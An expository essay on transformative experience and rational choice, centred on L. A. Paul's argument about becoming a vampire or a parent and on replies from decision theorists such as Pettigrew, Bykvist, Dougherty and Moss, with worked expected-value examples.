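# Transformative Experience and Choosing Value Changes One Cannot Evaluate in Advance

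## What it means to choose a change in one's own values

Philosophers call an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes her core values. Commonly suggested examples are having a first child, going to war, converting to a religion and moving to a distant country. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can rationally choose or refuse such an experience. The person choosing cannot tell beforehand what her life after the experience would be like, and she may later judge that life by different values from the ones she used to make the choice.

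In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a person who is offered a one-time chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. She would gain immortal strength and new sensations, but she would have to drink blood and avoid the sun. Her friends, who used to be much like her, have all accepted and are delighted. They reassure her that modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, but when she asks what being a vampire is like, they say a mere human cannot understand. Their enthusiasm is some evidence in favor of accepting, but it is hard to use because they now have the preferences of vampires, and she has to decide whether to acquire those preferences.

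Nobody gets this offer, but Paul thinks many real choices have the same structure. Her main example is the choice to have a first child. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) describes a couple who are healthy enough and rich enough to have one. They follow the advice in guides for prospective parents: they picture themselves in five and ten years' time, ask whether a baby would make their happy life happier, compare that picture with a life without children, and choose. Paul argues that choosing this way is not rational, whether or not they decide to have a child. Other philosophers dispute nearly every step of her argument, but most accept her description of the problem as the starting point.

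### Two kinds of transformation

Paul's notion of transformative experience has two parts. In an epistemic transformation, a person learns what an experience is like, which they could learn only by having it. A personal transformation changes a person's core preferences, goals or sense of who they are.

The epistemic part goes back to a thought experiment from the 1980s by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson argued from this that there are facts beyond the physical ones. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) argues instead that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember,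 imagine and recognise it, rather than knowing a fact.

Paul does not need to settle that dispute, because on either account Mary lacked something in the room that more reading would not have supplied. Paul argues that since Mary does not know how red looks, she also does not know whether she will find it delightful or terrifying. Even if somebody could assure her of delight, she would not know how intense it would be, or what delight at the sight of red is like. So when she chooses whether to see red, she does not know how much the experience would be worth to her.

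On Paul's account, a prospective parent is in Mary's position. She may have held dozens of babies and changed a nephew's nappies, but she has not felt the attachment to her own child. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul says a prospective parent cannot rehearse this attachment because its character depends heavily on the particular child, who does not exist yet.

Epistemic and personal transformation can occur separately. Paul's example of a purely epistemic transformation is tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people prize and others find repulsive. No description conveys the taste, so a person has to eat durian to learn what it is like, but eating it doesn't change who she is.

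A story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, illustrates a personal transformation without much of an epistemic one. A young Russian socialist from an aristocratic family will inherit a fortune when his relatives die. He realises that he may then lose his ideals, and he tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Given his background, he may already understand what a rich man's life is like, and he hates the person he can see he might become.

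Neither of these cases is very hard to handle. The durian eater can toss a coin, because little is at stake and she can judge the result afterwards by the same tastes she has now. The Russian cannot count on keeping his ideals, but he understands the future he faces, so he can judge it by those ideals in advance and take precautions. The hard case is a person who faces both transformations at once. She cannot judge the new life beforehand because she does not know what it is like, and by the time she can judge it, her values will have changed.

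Parenthood does not bring both the epistemic and the personal change to everyone. Paul accepts that some people have a child and keep their core preferences, though she adds that nobody can know beforehand whether this will be true of them. Pereira (2025), in *Transformative Experiences*, likewise says that none of the experiences usually listed as transformative is sure to transform everyone who goes through it. For people who do undergo both changes, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it as an open empirical question whether the epistemic change has to come before the personal one or whether they can happen at the same time.

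### Expected value, and where it breaks down

The standard account of rational choice uses the notion of expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a bet of $100 on a football team. The team has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a win would bring the bettor $105 on top of her stake. The expected value of the bet in dollars is

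0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.50.

Not betting has an expected value of zero, so somebody who maximises expected value will bet.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, rather than whether to take the bet, and rates her life without children at 60 on her own scale. She has read a good deal and thinks parenthood has an 80 per cent chance of going well for her and a 20 per cent chance of going badly. If a good outcome is worth 80 to her and a bad one is worth 10, the expected value of parenthood is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66, and she should have the child. If a good outcome is worth only 70, the expected value is 58, and she should not.

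The decision therefore depends on a number that, if Paul is right, the woman cannot find. Better statistics would not help her, even if the 80 per cent were exact. Nor is it enough to describe the outcome as "going well". Paul considers a similar suggestion that someone new to Vegemite, an Australian spread that some people love and others cannot stand, could list "tastes delicious" and "tastes disgusting" as the possible outcomes. She replies that the newcomer still does not know how delicious or how disgusting it would taste, and so has nothing to enter in the calculation. Paul accepts that ordinary people choose rationally with approximate values, but she claims that the prospective parent does not have even those.

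Suppose next that the gap is filled. In her Edge talk, Paul imagines a woman who is happy without children, thinks of herself as child-free and doesn't want to become a parent. All the research and everyone she asks agree that if she had a child, she would rate being a parent far above her old life. With invented numbers, her situation might look like this.

| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
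|---|---|---|
| By the values she has now | 60 | 30 |
| By the values she would have as a parent | 40 | 90 |

This table has every value filled in. The woman stays childless if she calculates with the top row and has a child if she calculates with the bottom row. Both calculations are correct, because the definition of expected value doesn't specify whose values to use. This problem didn't arise in the bet on the football team, because the bettor values money equally before and after the match. Paul finds something alienating in the advice to choose the higher number, since the woman would have to overrule her present self for the sake of someone she does not want to become.

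Waiting to see how she feels afterward would not help her either. If she stays childless, she keeps the values in the top row, and if she has the child, she acquires those in the bottom row. Either way, she chose well by the values she ends up with. If the two rows were swapped, she would regret either choice. So later satisfaction or regret is much weaker evidence about a transformative choice than about a choice of breakfast.

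Real prospective parents may face both problems at once. The woman in the table knew what her later values would be. Someone who does not know this cannot fill in the bottom row, and cannot be sure that the two lives would rank in the same order there as in the top row.

### What counts as a change in values

People often say that they want different things from the things they used to want. Only some of them have changed their values.

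Some people who seem to have changed their values have only learned a fact. For example, a woman has ruled out children because she believes that a long absence would end her career. She then learns that her employer gives a year's leave and holds the job open, and now she wants a child. She cares about work and family as much as before, but now knows she can have both. Others discover what they already valued. A man who has always called himself indifferent to children holds a friend's baby and realises that he has envied parents for years. He has learned something about himself, as does someone who tastes durian and finds out how her existing tastes respond to something new.

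In what follows, "a change in values" means that a person comes to value something she did not value before, not even deep down. For example, a woman who was indifferent to children may come to care more about one particular child than about the career she had arranged her life around. The standard she judges by has itself changed, and changes of this kind make transformative choice a philosophical problem.

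News can change a person's values, which makes it harder to distinguish a change in values from learning a fact. After a frightening diagnosis, someone may care much less about status, but she may not have reached that view by reasoning from what she already cared about. A reasonable test is whether her earlier self, given the same information, would have drawn the same conclusion from the values she had then. If so, she has only learned a fact.

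Many parents report caring about different things after having children, which suggests that a person's fundamental values can change. The economist Gary Becker held instead that one can in general explain behaviour by supposing that people maximise expected utility relative to tastes that are fixed and the same for everyone. A follower of Becker could say that a new parent who stops going to parties likes them as much as ever but finds them harder to attend, now that she needs a babysitter and a night's sleep. With enough ingenuity one can probably tell a story like that about any change, but that is not much of a reason to believe it. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* tests how far Becker's view goes by comparing three formal models of how people revise their preferences. Two of them keep a person's fundamental desires fixed and let only her information or her other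 beliefs change, while the most general one drops that restriction.

*A model of non-informational preference change* argues that the standard theory, on which people change their preferences only by acquiring information, cannot account for changes that come from experience. Its alternative treats each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which motivate a given person at a given time. Her preferences can change when different dimensions begin to motivate her, even if she has learned nothing new about the options. For a parent, the dimensions might include money, sleep, freedom to travel and closeness to a child. She knew from the start how life with a child and life without one compared on each of them, but closeness now matters a great deal to her and travel very little.

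Paul mentions sociological evidence that having a child changes people's preferences, so that they come to rate well a life they would have rated badly beforehand. It is hard to be sure that this has happened in a single case, even one's own. A mother who says she always wanted this life may have discovered something about herself, or she may just as well have changed and be reading her new values back into her past.

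To choose a change in one's values is to take an option while expecting that it will, or may well, change them. A couple who decide to have a child make this kind of choice. They need not want their values to change, and most likely they are choosing it because they want a baby. Values can also change without anyone choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a long love affair, in which two people smile at each other, then have coffee, then dinner. No single step transforms either of them, but decades later both have priorities that they never decided on and could not have imagined at the start.

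### Choices that a society makes

Whole societies can be in the same position as the couple. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* says that transformative experiences raise problems for governments deciding how far they may intervene in people's lives, and for societies thinking about how to shape humanity's far future. Economists usually assess an environmental policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but as *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) points out, a large enough policy may alter those preferences. As in the two-row table, a policy that gets a country to eat less meat may look like a large sacrifice by the tastes people had before it and a small one by the tastes they acquire under it. Education may work in a similar way. Berggren (2026), in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, uses a formal model to show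 how people who pursue higher standards also raise the benchmark by which they judge their lives, so that they may live better and be less happy. A government that relied only on satisfaction surveys could then conclude that its schools were doing harm. Unlike the couple, a society also chooses for many people who are not yet alive, and who will apply the later standards without ever having held the earlier ones.

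## The view that such choices cannot be made rationally in the ordinary way

Paul objects to the way the couple choose, and not to either of the options open to them. The argument in her 2014 book runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person must give each possible outcome at least an approximate value, and must have good grounds for it.
2. In big personal choices, what she mainly needs is the outcome's subjective value, the value of living through it.
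3. To find that value in a way that makes the choice authentically hers, she has to imagine the outcome from the inside.
4. She cannot imagine from the inside a kind of experience she has never had.
5. A transformative outcome contains a kind of experience she has never had.

It follows that she has no well-grounded value to put on the transformative outcome, and so cannot compare it with anything else.

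On this view, a rational choice needs good grounds, so a lucky guess doesn't qualify. A woman might guess that she would love being a parent, have a child and find that she guessed right. Paul says that her choice was still not rational. Similarly, someone who takes the train because she believes, without evidence, that the plane will crash is choosing the best option given her beliefs, but she isn't choosing rationally.

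Paul uses "subjective value" to mean more than pleasure. It includes what it is like to have the beliefs, emotions and desires that come with a life, so a life with little pleasure could still rate highly. She deliberately leaves other values out. Bykvist (2015) notes in a review of the book that Paul concedes a person could rationally refuse to become a vampire because they think it immoral. Paul is describing how affluent people in the modern West think they ought to decide, so her argument does not apply to couples who had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm.

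Many readers will want to object to the step about imagination, since the woman could find out what usually happens to people like her. Paul answers with the case of Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy. Sally learns that childless people are more likely to end up better off, and for that reason alone decides not to have a child. Paul accepts that this may be rational, but she finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings about having a child play no part in the decision. Authenticity, in Paul's sense, requires the person who will live the life to value it from her own point of view. Paul allows an exception where the science is very accurate. According to Villiger (2024), in a survey article also called *Transformative Experience*, she thinks that someone can authentically refuse heroin without being able to imagine what taking it is like. Many critics reply that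 testimony and statistics are good enough for parenthood too, but Paul's complaint is that Sally leaves out her own feelings, and better data would not change that.

Paul weakened the claim about imagination in the book's afterword, where, Bykvist reports, she says it is more plausible that only some features of an experience matter to its value. If so, a woman who has gone without sleep and has been devoted to somebody vulnerable may know enough to give parenthood a rough value. The parenthood example would then be hard to defend in its original form. Paul's example of a man deaf from birth who is deciding whether to have a cochlear implant is much easier to defend, since nothing in his life so far resembles hearing.

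### Missing values and uncertain ones

Paul thinks a prospective parent is worse off than someone choosing under ordinary uncertainty. In her Edge talk, she imagines a traveller in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which he likes, and durian, which he has never tasted. She says the value of tasting durian is, in a certain sense, not defined for him, so he has no preference between the two tastes and cannot use taste to choose.

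Decision theorists have rules for people who know very little. Under the maximin rule, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under the maximax rule, she chooses the option whose best outcome is best. The woman who rates her childless life at 60 might value parenthood at 80 if it went well and 10 if it went badly. She would then stay childless under maximin, because 60 is more than 10, and have the child under maximax, because 80 is more than 60. She can follow either rule without knowing how likely parenthood is to go well, but not without knowing the values of 80 and 10. Paul points out that a diner in the American Midwest can sensibly order the steak by maximin because she has eaten good steak, good seafood and bad seafood before. The newcomer to Vegemite has no past experience of it from which to assign such values.

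"Not defined" could mean either that parenthood has a value for the woman that she cannot find out, or that no such value exists yet. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* mostly makes the first, weaker claim. Paul says there that if a perfect duplicate of the woman had a child and told her what values to assign, she could use them, which suggests that there was a value to report. In a later reply to the philosopher John Collins, which Villiger quotes, Paul goes further and says that somebody who cannot represent an outcome in the necessary way has no psychologically real value for it, and on some views no real preference either.

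Which claim is right matters because a person can assign probabilities to a hidden number, as a bettor does with a face-down card, but not to a number that doesn't exist. Bykvist thinks Paul can make only the weaker claim if an experience gets its subjective value from how the person responds to it. The would-be vampire would then need evidence about what she will like as a vampire, but she wouldn't need to know what being one is like.

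Whether there is a number at all depends on what values are. Paul treats them as real mental states that a person can consult. Economists who work with revealed preference theory instead start from the preferences people show in their choices, and call those preferences rational if they satisfy certain axioms of consistency. On their theory, a woman can rationally have a child without having any such mental state to consult.

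Paul also assumes that rationality concerns how a person deliberates as well as which option she takes. Villiger imagines somebody who decides to try for a child if it rains on her next birthday. If it rains, and having a child happens to maximise her expected utility, a theory that assesses only the option taken will count her as rational. Paul's position here seems stronger than her critics', because a person deciding what to do gets no help from hearing that one of her options is best by values she cannot consult.

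The assumption that subjective value can outweigh everything else is more doubtful. A couple may want to pass on their genes, or think it good to bring a happy person into the world, and they could perhaps choose on that basis and leave the unknown value out. Paul replies that living as a parent might turn out to be so good or so bad that none of the known values would matter. She accepts that known values can decide the choice when the stakes are low. For example, if the Australian tourist board paid foreigners handsomely to taste Vegemite, they could rationally take the money.

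Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson reply that this is a worry only for "texture fetishists", people for whom an outcome's value depends very largely on the texture of experiencing it. Villiger disagrees and defends Paul. According to Marcus Arvan's entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), an empirical study by Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli indicates that subjective value plays only a minor role in how people decide. This would not refute Paul, whose argument is about people who do choose by subjective value, but there may be fewer of them than she supposes.

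### Big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) had already reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Big Decisions* compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) illustrates the three sizes of decision with the example of a shopper. Planning the week's groceries is a medium decision, well suited to weighing costs and benefits. Choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision. She has no reason to prefer any of them, so she just picks one. A big decision would give her the tastes, beliefs and habits of a friend from a very different culture.

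Ullmann-Margalit says big decisions have four features. They change the core of the person who makes them, they cannot be revoked, the person makes them fully aware of what they are doing, and the rejected option casts a shadow over the person's life afterwards. One of her examples is Edward VIII's decision to give up the British throne for the woman he loved.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues that decision theory fails here because a big decision replaces some of the beliefs and desires that a person uses to weigh her options, which Ullmann-Margalit calls her rationality base. A calculation made from the old base has no obvious authority for judging the life that follows, and the person does not yet have the new base to calculate from. Ullmann-Margalit therefore says that people "opt" in such cases rather than choose. Her argument has little to do with whether they can imagine the outcome.

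In a footnote, Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. His meta-preferences, meaning his preferences about which preferences to have, do not settle whether he chose rightly, because they changed too. Before the child was born, he did not want to have the preferences of a boring parent, but afterwards he approved of the man he had become. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he opted rightly, and then who is asking the question and on whose behalf anyone could answer it.

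This man was not ignorant in the way Paul's prospective parent is. He had watched the same thing happen to all his friends, and he predicted his own future correctly. So even if Paul's critics are right that a person can estimate the value of a life she has never lived, the man's difficulty remains. Bykvist concludes his review with much the same view, saying that the trouble with transformative choices has more to do with changes in our deepest values than with our ignorance of what the new life is like.

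According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ullmann-Margalit thinks that a person who cannot opt rationally may still act reasonably, by making the break in her life smaller and easier to reverse. For example, a couple who are unsure about marriage can live together first. This advice is much less useful for a decision like having a child, which people cannot do for a trial period.

### Converting and drifting

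Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, a paper from the mid-1980s, already contrasts opting with two other ways of acquiring new values, converting and drifting. A convert may change as deeply as someone who opts, but she typically feels that a truth has taken hold of her, not that she is weighing two open possibilities. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit also counts leaving a faith and taking up or abandoning communism as conversions, and she quotes William James on conversions brought about by love, ambition or revenge.

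A person drifts when she goes through a change this large in small steps, without noticing at the time that she is making a big decision. Imagine a law graduate who wants to work in legal aid but joins a corporate firm for two years to pay off her loans. Then a good case comes up, so she stays another year, and after that she has a mortgage. Each time, she has a sound reason given her values at that moment. Ten years later she no longer wants to work in legal aid, and she can't name the day she gave it up. Each of these medium decisions was rational by the standards of decision theory. But she never compared the life she started with to the one she ended up in, and she might well have refused the whole exchange if someone had offered it at the beginning.

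Drifting may be more common than opting. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, as summarised by Villiger, argue that the accidents of life force many and perhaps most transformative experiences on people. They also describe cumulative transformations, which happen gradually, as the long love affair did. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example of these from Jennifer Morton, in which students may enter an elite university with no wish to protect the elite and graduate as members of it who want to defend its interests.

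Because values can also change through drifting, a person cannot be sure of keeping her present values by declining every transformative choice. The graduate's values changed even though she neither accepted nor declined one. A woman who decides against having children may also change through the experiences she has instead of motherhood. Drifting also complicates Ullmann-Margalit's advice to proceed by small steps. Someone who moves in with a partner as a trial can drift into marriage if she never asks herself how the trial is going. The small steps protect her only if she occasionally considers where they are leading.

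### Choosing in order to find out

On Ullmann-Margalit's account, a person who opts lacks sufficient reasons for the choice. Paul thinks one good reason is still available, which she calls revelatory value. She suggests that prospective parents ask whether they want to discover what being a parent is like and who they would become, instead of asking whether they would enjoy it, since they can't know that.

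This proposal has several strengths. The woman can answer the new question today, because it concerns a desire she already has. Her answer doesn't depend on whether parenthood would go well for her, since the value of finding out is supposed to hold either way. It is also authentically her own, unlike Sally's decision to defer to the statistics. And she can rationally answer no. Someone who is content with her life and has no wish to find out who she would be as a mother has a good reason to stay childless, without pretending to know that she would have been unhappy. The proposal also fits the way some people talk about emigrating or joining an expedition. They want to see what it does to them, and they would not regret going if it were hard.

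Few philosophers have accepted Paul's proposal that people can make such choices rationally by deciding whether they want to discover what the experience is like. Bykvist objects that many normal people, himself included, do not care about such discovery, and he doubts that this is irrational. Others object that having a child to find out what it is like fails to consider the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Paul could reply that this is a moral objection, which would apply equally to any self-interested reason for having children. The reply seems fair as far as it goes, because Paul set morality aside at the start.

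A more serious objection is that Paul's own argument also applies to the value of discovery. Suppose the woman values her present life at 60 and finding out who she would become at 15. If the unknown value of living as a parent is *v*, she has to compare *v* + 15 with 60 without knowing *v*. Paul said that the couple who wanted to pass on their genes could not ignore *v*, because it might swamp what they did know. Paul would have to explain why *v* cannot swamp the value of discovery as well, and Villiger, looking back over ten years of debate, says that nobody has yet done so.

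Critics also ask what kind of value revelatory value is. If it lies in what the discovery feels like, it is a subjective value, and the woman cannot know it until she has made the discovery. If it lies in something else, such as a wider range of experience, it is one more non-subjective value, and Paul has argued that those cannot settle the matter on their own. A defender might answer that the woman has made discoveries before, at school or in a foreign city, and so knows well enough what discovering is like. That would give her a rough value for discovery in general, but she still would not know what it is like to discover this particular life, and the swamping would remain.

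Finally, the proposal does not help a person choose between two transformative experiences. A school-leaver, for example, might be deciding whether to join the army or take a job in a foreign country. She would discover who she would become whichever she chose, so wanting to find out gives her no reason to prefer one. Agnes Callard similarly objects that valuing revelation for its own sake gives a person no way to value one revelation above another. Paul could reply that the school-leaver may be more curious about one life than the other, but it is hard to see what would justify the greater curiosity if she cannot imagine what living either life would be like.

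Capps (2018) argues in *Even Worse Than It Seems* that such cases make the original problem worse. He calls them transformative selections, and he complains that philosophers have discussed only the choice between one transformation and the familiar status quo. A familiar option gives the chooser something known to compare the alternative with. Rachel McKinnon, for example, argues that a trans person whose present life is bad enough can rationally decide to transition without knowing exactly what life afterwards will be like. Her argument works because the person knows how terrible the present life is. A transformative selection includes no familiar option, since the school-leaver can't go on being a schoolgirl. If she joins the army, she gives up the life abroad, and she knows no more about the value of that life than about the value of life in the army. This is why Arvan describes Capps's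 difficulty as one of unknowable costs.

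## The view that these are ordinary decisions under uncertainty

Many decision theorists think transformative choices are ordinary decisions under uncertainty. A farmer decides what to plant without knowing how much rain will fall, and a patient agrees to an operation without knowing whether it will work. A prospective parent likewise doesn't know how much she would value being a parent, and decision theory is meant for people who lack facts. Villiger attributes to Yoaav Isaacs the view that standard decision theory can easily handle transformative choices, which simply involve a lot of uncertainty.

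Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, apply Paul's argument to an everyday choice. Suppose somebody asks Mary, the scientist from the black-and-white room, on a date soon after her release. There is a small chance that accepting will one day lead her to have a child. To calculate the expected value of accepting, she needs a value for that outcome, and a tiny probability multiplied by an unknown value is still an unknown number. The same problem arises for nearly every choice, because each carries some chance of a first bereavement or a first mid-life crisis. So either hardly anybody ever chooses rationally, or Paul's argument contains a mistake.

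### Knowing that something is good without knowing what it is like

Dougherty and colleagues think a person may be able to judge an experience's value even if she does not know what it is like. They imagine a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, where customers have an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in.

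Most people do not know what torture or a year in solitary confinement is like, but they know that both are terrible. It would be rational to turn down an offer of a few dollars to undergo torture. Dougherty and colleagues explain this by separating what an experience is like from how much a person values it. Mary may prefer the taste of sugar while her prison guard prefers salt, and a person can learn which she would prefer without tasting either.

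Behaviour is also evidence of value. Anyone who watches a dog chase a seagull along a beach can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Similar experiences are evidence too. If Mary has hated every very salty food she has tried, she will probably hate Vegemite. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves watching children develop, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks, has some grounds for estimating how much he would value being a parent. Zimmerman and Ullman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, model this kind of inference. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can expect a yellow one not to be very different.

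Elizabeth Harman suggested that looking after a much younger sibling could teach somebody a good deal about parenthood. Paul replied that in that case having a child might not be transformative for that person, because the transformation had already happened. This reply preserves Paul's definition but makes the problem smaller, since the more a person has cared for others, the less Paul's argument applies to her.

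Paul's main reply to the mystery box is the complaint she makes about Sally: someone who relies on other people's reports does not choose authentically. Dougherty and colleagues answer that "first-personal" deliberation can mean either imagining oneself into the outcome or aiming to satisfy one's own desires. They think only the second matters for authenticity, and a person can aim at her own desires while relying on testimony. Paul's example of Anne is the reverse of Sally. Anne has always thought a child would make her miserable, learns that having one would maximise her utility, and has one for that reason. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has simply corrected a mistaken belief about what would be good for her.

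Pettigrew (2015), in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, offers a test for whether someone is merely following the crowd. Suppose he reads that 70 per cent of a large sample of parents assign a high value to being a parent, and he takes 70 per cent as the probability that he would too. If he then learned that the people in the sample differ drastically from him in everything else they value, he would stop relying on the figure. Someone who only wanted to do what most people do would have no reason to stop, so Pettigrew must have been using the survey to find out about himself.

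Khan (2021), in *Rational preference in transformative experiences*, criticizes Paul's notion of authenticity directly, arguing that Paul's definition of it undermines her own argument. As Villiger explains the criticism, Paul requires imaginative acquaintance with the outcomes for rational preferences as well as authentic ones, so it is hard to see how a choice could be rational but inauthentic.

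These replies seem right if Anne's preferences stay the same, since the evidence then shows her how to satisfy them. They are less convincing if having a child would change what she wants. She would then have evidence about the preferences of the person she would become, and Paul could still ask why she should act on those. Dougherty and colleagues accept that this is a real problem, but they say it is an old one, about whether future desires give a person reasons now, and that it would arise even if Anne knew exactly what parenthood was like.

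The mystery box case is also simpler than real life because all the customers agree. Paul said in correspondence that Mary can rationally trust testimony like theirs, but that people vary widely in how they value many transformative experiences. In a more realistic version of the durian case, Mary reads in a guidebook that many people consider the fruit a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting. Her pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her guards say it is no big deal. She can't tell how large the minority is, or how much pleasure to expect from a fruit described as the king of fruits.

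Dougherty and colleagues compare someone facing a transformative choice to the person in a puzzle by Adam Elga. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody knows how confident one should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Some philosophers conclude that a person with evidence like this should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Whether or not they are right, the difficulty doesn't come from not knowing what an experience is like, because toothpaste is familiar.

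### Letting other values decide

Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson give a different defence of ordinary decision theory in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), which includes their complaint about "texture fetishists". They think that, for most people, an outcome's other values may be enough to settle the choice, even if the value of living through it stays unknown.

The values a person can judge in advance are enough to settle a choice if the unknown value is too small to reverse it. Suppose a woman adds up everything about parenthood she can judge in advance, such as the relationship with her child and what she would have to give up at work, and finds parenthood 12 points better than staying childless. If the unknown experience could add or subtract at most 8 points, she should have the child whatever the experience turns out to be like. If it could subtract 20, the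 known values do not settle the choice. Paul's worry that the unknown value might swamp the others therefore depends on how large that value could be, which evidence can help us judge.

In *What's So Great About Experience?* (2015), Kauppinen gives reasons to think that the value of the experience itself should play a fairly small part in these decisions. Kauppinen holds that an experience is good in itself only so far as it contributes to happiness, and research suggests that people greatly overestimate how much major life events will change their happiness. When the choice to have a child is a hard one, Kauppinen says, a person will probably be about as happy on average in the long run either way. She should therefore choose by other goods, such as achievement and close relationships, and by how the choice fits the story of her life so far. One couple might have a child as the next stage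 of their life together, while another stays childless because they have dedicated themselves to a cause.

This advice is sensible, but it will not persuade everyone. Kauppinen's claim about happiness rests on statistics about other people, which Paul thinks a person cannot authentically rely on. The claim is also about averages, and Kauppinen makes an exception for extreme outcomes, whose quality he thinks people can predict. Villiger, who sides with Paul here, notes that a personal transformation may also affect values other than subjective value. The couple with a cause may stop caring about it once they have a child, and then the value they treated as stable in their calculation has changed too.

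In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) later concedes that Paul's account has an important grain of truth when it concerns trying a new taste in safe surroundings, with no important objective values at stake. On this view, the account fits tasting durian much better than having a child.

### Treating one's own future values as an unknown fact

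Pettigrew's own solution keeps subjective value in the calculation. He uses the example of a person deciding whether to apply to adopt a child. The usual way to set up her decision is to list two possible states of the world, one in which the application would succeed and one in which it would fail. Paul objects that she has no value to assign to success.

Pettigrew's remedy, which he calls fine-graining, is to divide the states more finely. Instead of the single state "I succeed", she lists "I succeed and would value being a parent at 10", "I succeed and would value it at 3", and so on. She now knows the value of every outcome, because each description includes it. She doesn't know which description is true, but she can assign each one a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability that she would value parenthood at *uᵢ*, and she is sure to succeed, then the expected value of applying is the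 sum of the products *pᵢuᵢ*. She can calculate this without knowing what any of the outcomes is like, because the possible values are just numbers, and other parents' reports are evidence about which of them is hers.

Suppose, for example, that a woman thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would value parenthood at 6 and a 30 per cent chance that she would value it at −4. The expected value of having a child is

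0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 4.2 − 1.2 = 3.

If she values staying childless at 2, she should have the child. The two options would have equal expected value if the chance of her valuing parenthood at 6 were 60 per cent, and the actual chance is ten percentage points higher.

The size of the values matters as much as the percentages. *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew 2017) uses an invented survey in which 10 per cent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. Seven out of ten put a positive value on being a parent, but the expected value is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. A survey that only asked parents whether they were glad to have had children would suggest the opposite. The woman therefore has to know how glad or sorry they are, on the same scale as her own 2 for staying childless. Real parents don't answer in those units. They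 say that it was the best thing they ever did, which doesn't tell her what number to use, so she is in about the same position as Mary after hearing from the pen pal.

Fine-graining answers the complaint that she has nothing to enter in the calculation, provided there is some fact about how much she would value parenthood. It doesn't settle whether the values she would have as a parent are the right ones to use. Pettigrew answers that question separately, by weighing the values of all her selves. The survey covers only people who had children. Many of those who expected to hate parenthood will have stayed childless, so 70 per cent may be too high for someone hesitating.

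### Belonging to an unusual group

Sarah Moss has turned this kind of doubt into a general objection. In her view, a probability gives people a reason to act only if they know it, and they don't know it if they can't rule out belonging to some relevant group for which the figure is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with childbirth. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. The 50 per cent figure is then wrong for a woman who plans to decline one, and a woman who hasn't decided doesn't know what her chance is.

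The woman with the 70 per cent figure may be in the same position. Suppose she is a rather anxious person, and that among anxious parents only 40 per cent value parenthood at 6 while the rest value it at −4. Her calculation becomes

0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−4) = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

Since 0 is less than 2, she should now stay childless. Only the group whose answers she looks at has changed. She also belongs to many other groups, such as people with demanding jobs and people whose parents live nearby, and she may have no figures for any of them.

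If she knows only that her chance is between 40 and 70 per cent, the expected value of having a child is between 0 and 3. What she may do then depends on the decision theory she adopts for ranges of probability. On a liberal theory, an option is permissible if it comes out best on at least one probability in the range, so she may have a child or not. On a conservative theory, an option is permissible only if it comes out best on every probability in the range, so neither option is permissible.

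Pettigrew replies that Moss's objection applies to ordinary decisions too, so even if she is right, she hasn't shown that transformative choices are special. A doctor may know that a treatment cured 98 per cent of trial patients and made the other 2 per cent much worse, but she can't rule out that her own patient belongs to a group with a different cure rate. If this uncertainty prevents the woman from choosing rationally, it also prevents the doctor from doing so.

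He accepts that someone who copies the 70 per cent figure without further thought is not justified in relying on it. He compares her to a person who sees one of two identical twins and believes it is Craig, despite knowing that he can't tell Craig from Charlie. But he thinks she doesn't have to rule out belonging to an unusual group, as long as she includes that possibility in her calculation. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the figure for anxious parents is the right one for her, the expected value of having a child is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and she should still have the child. The answer changes only if that chance is more than a third.

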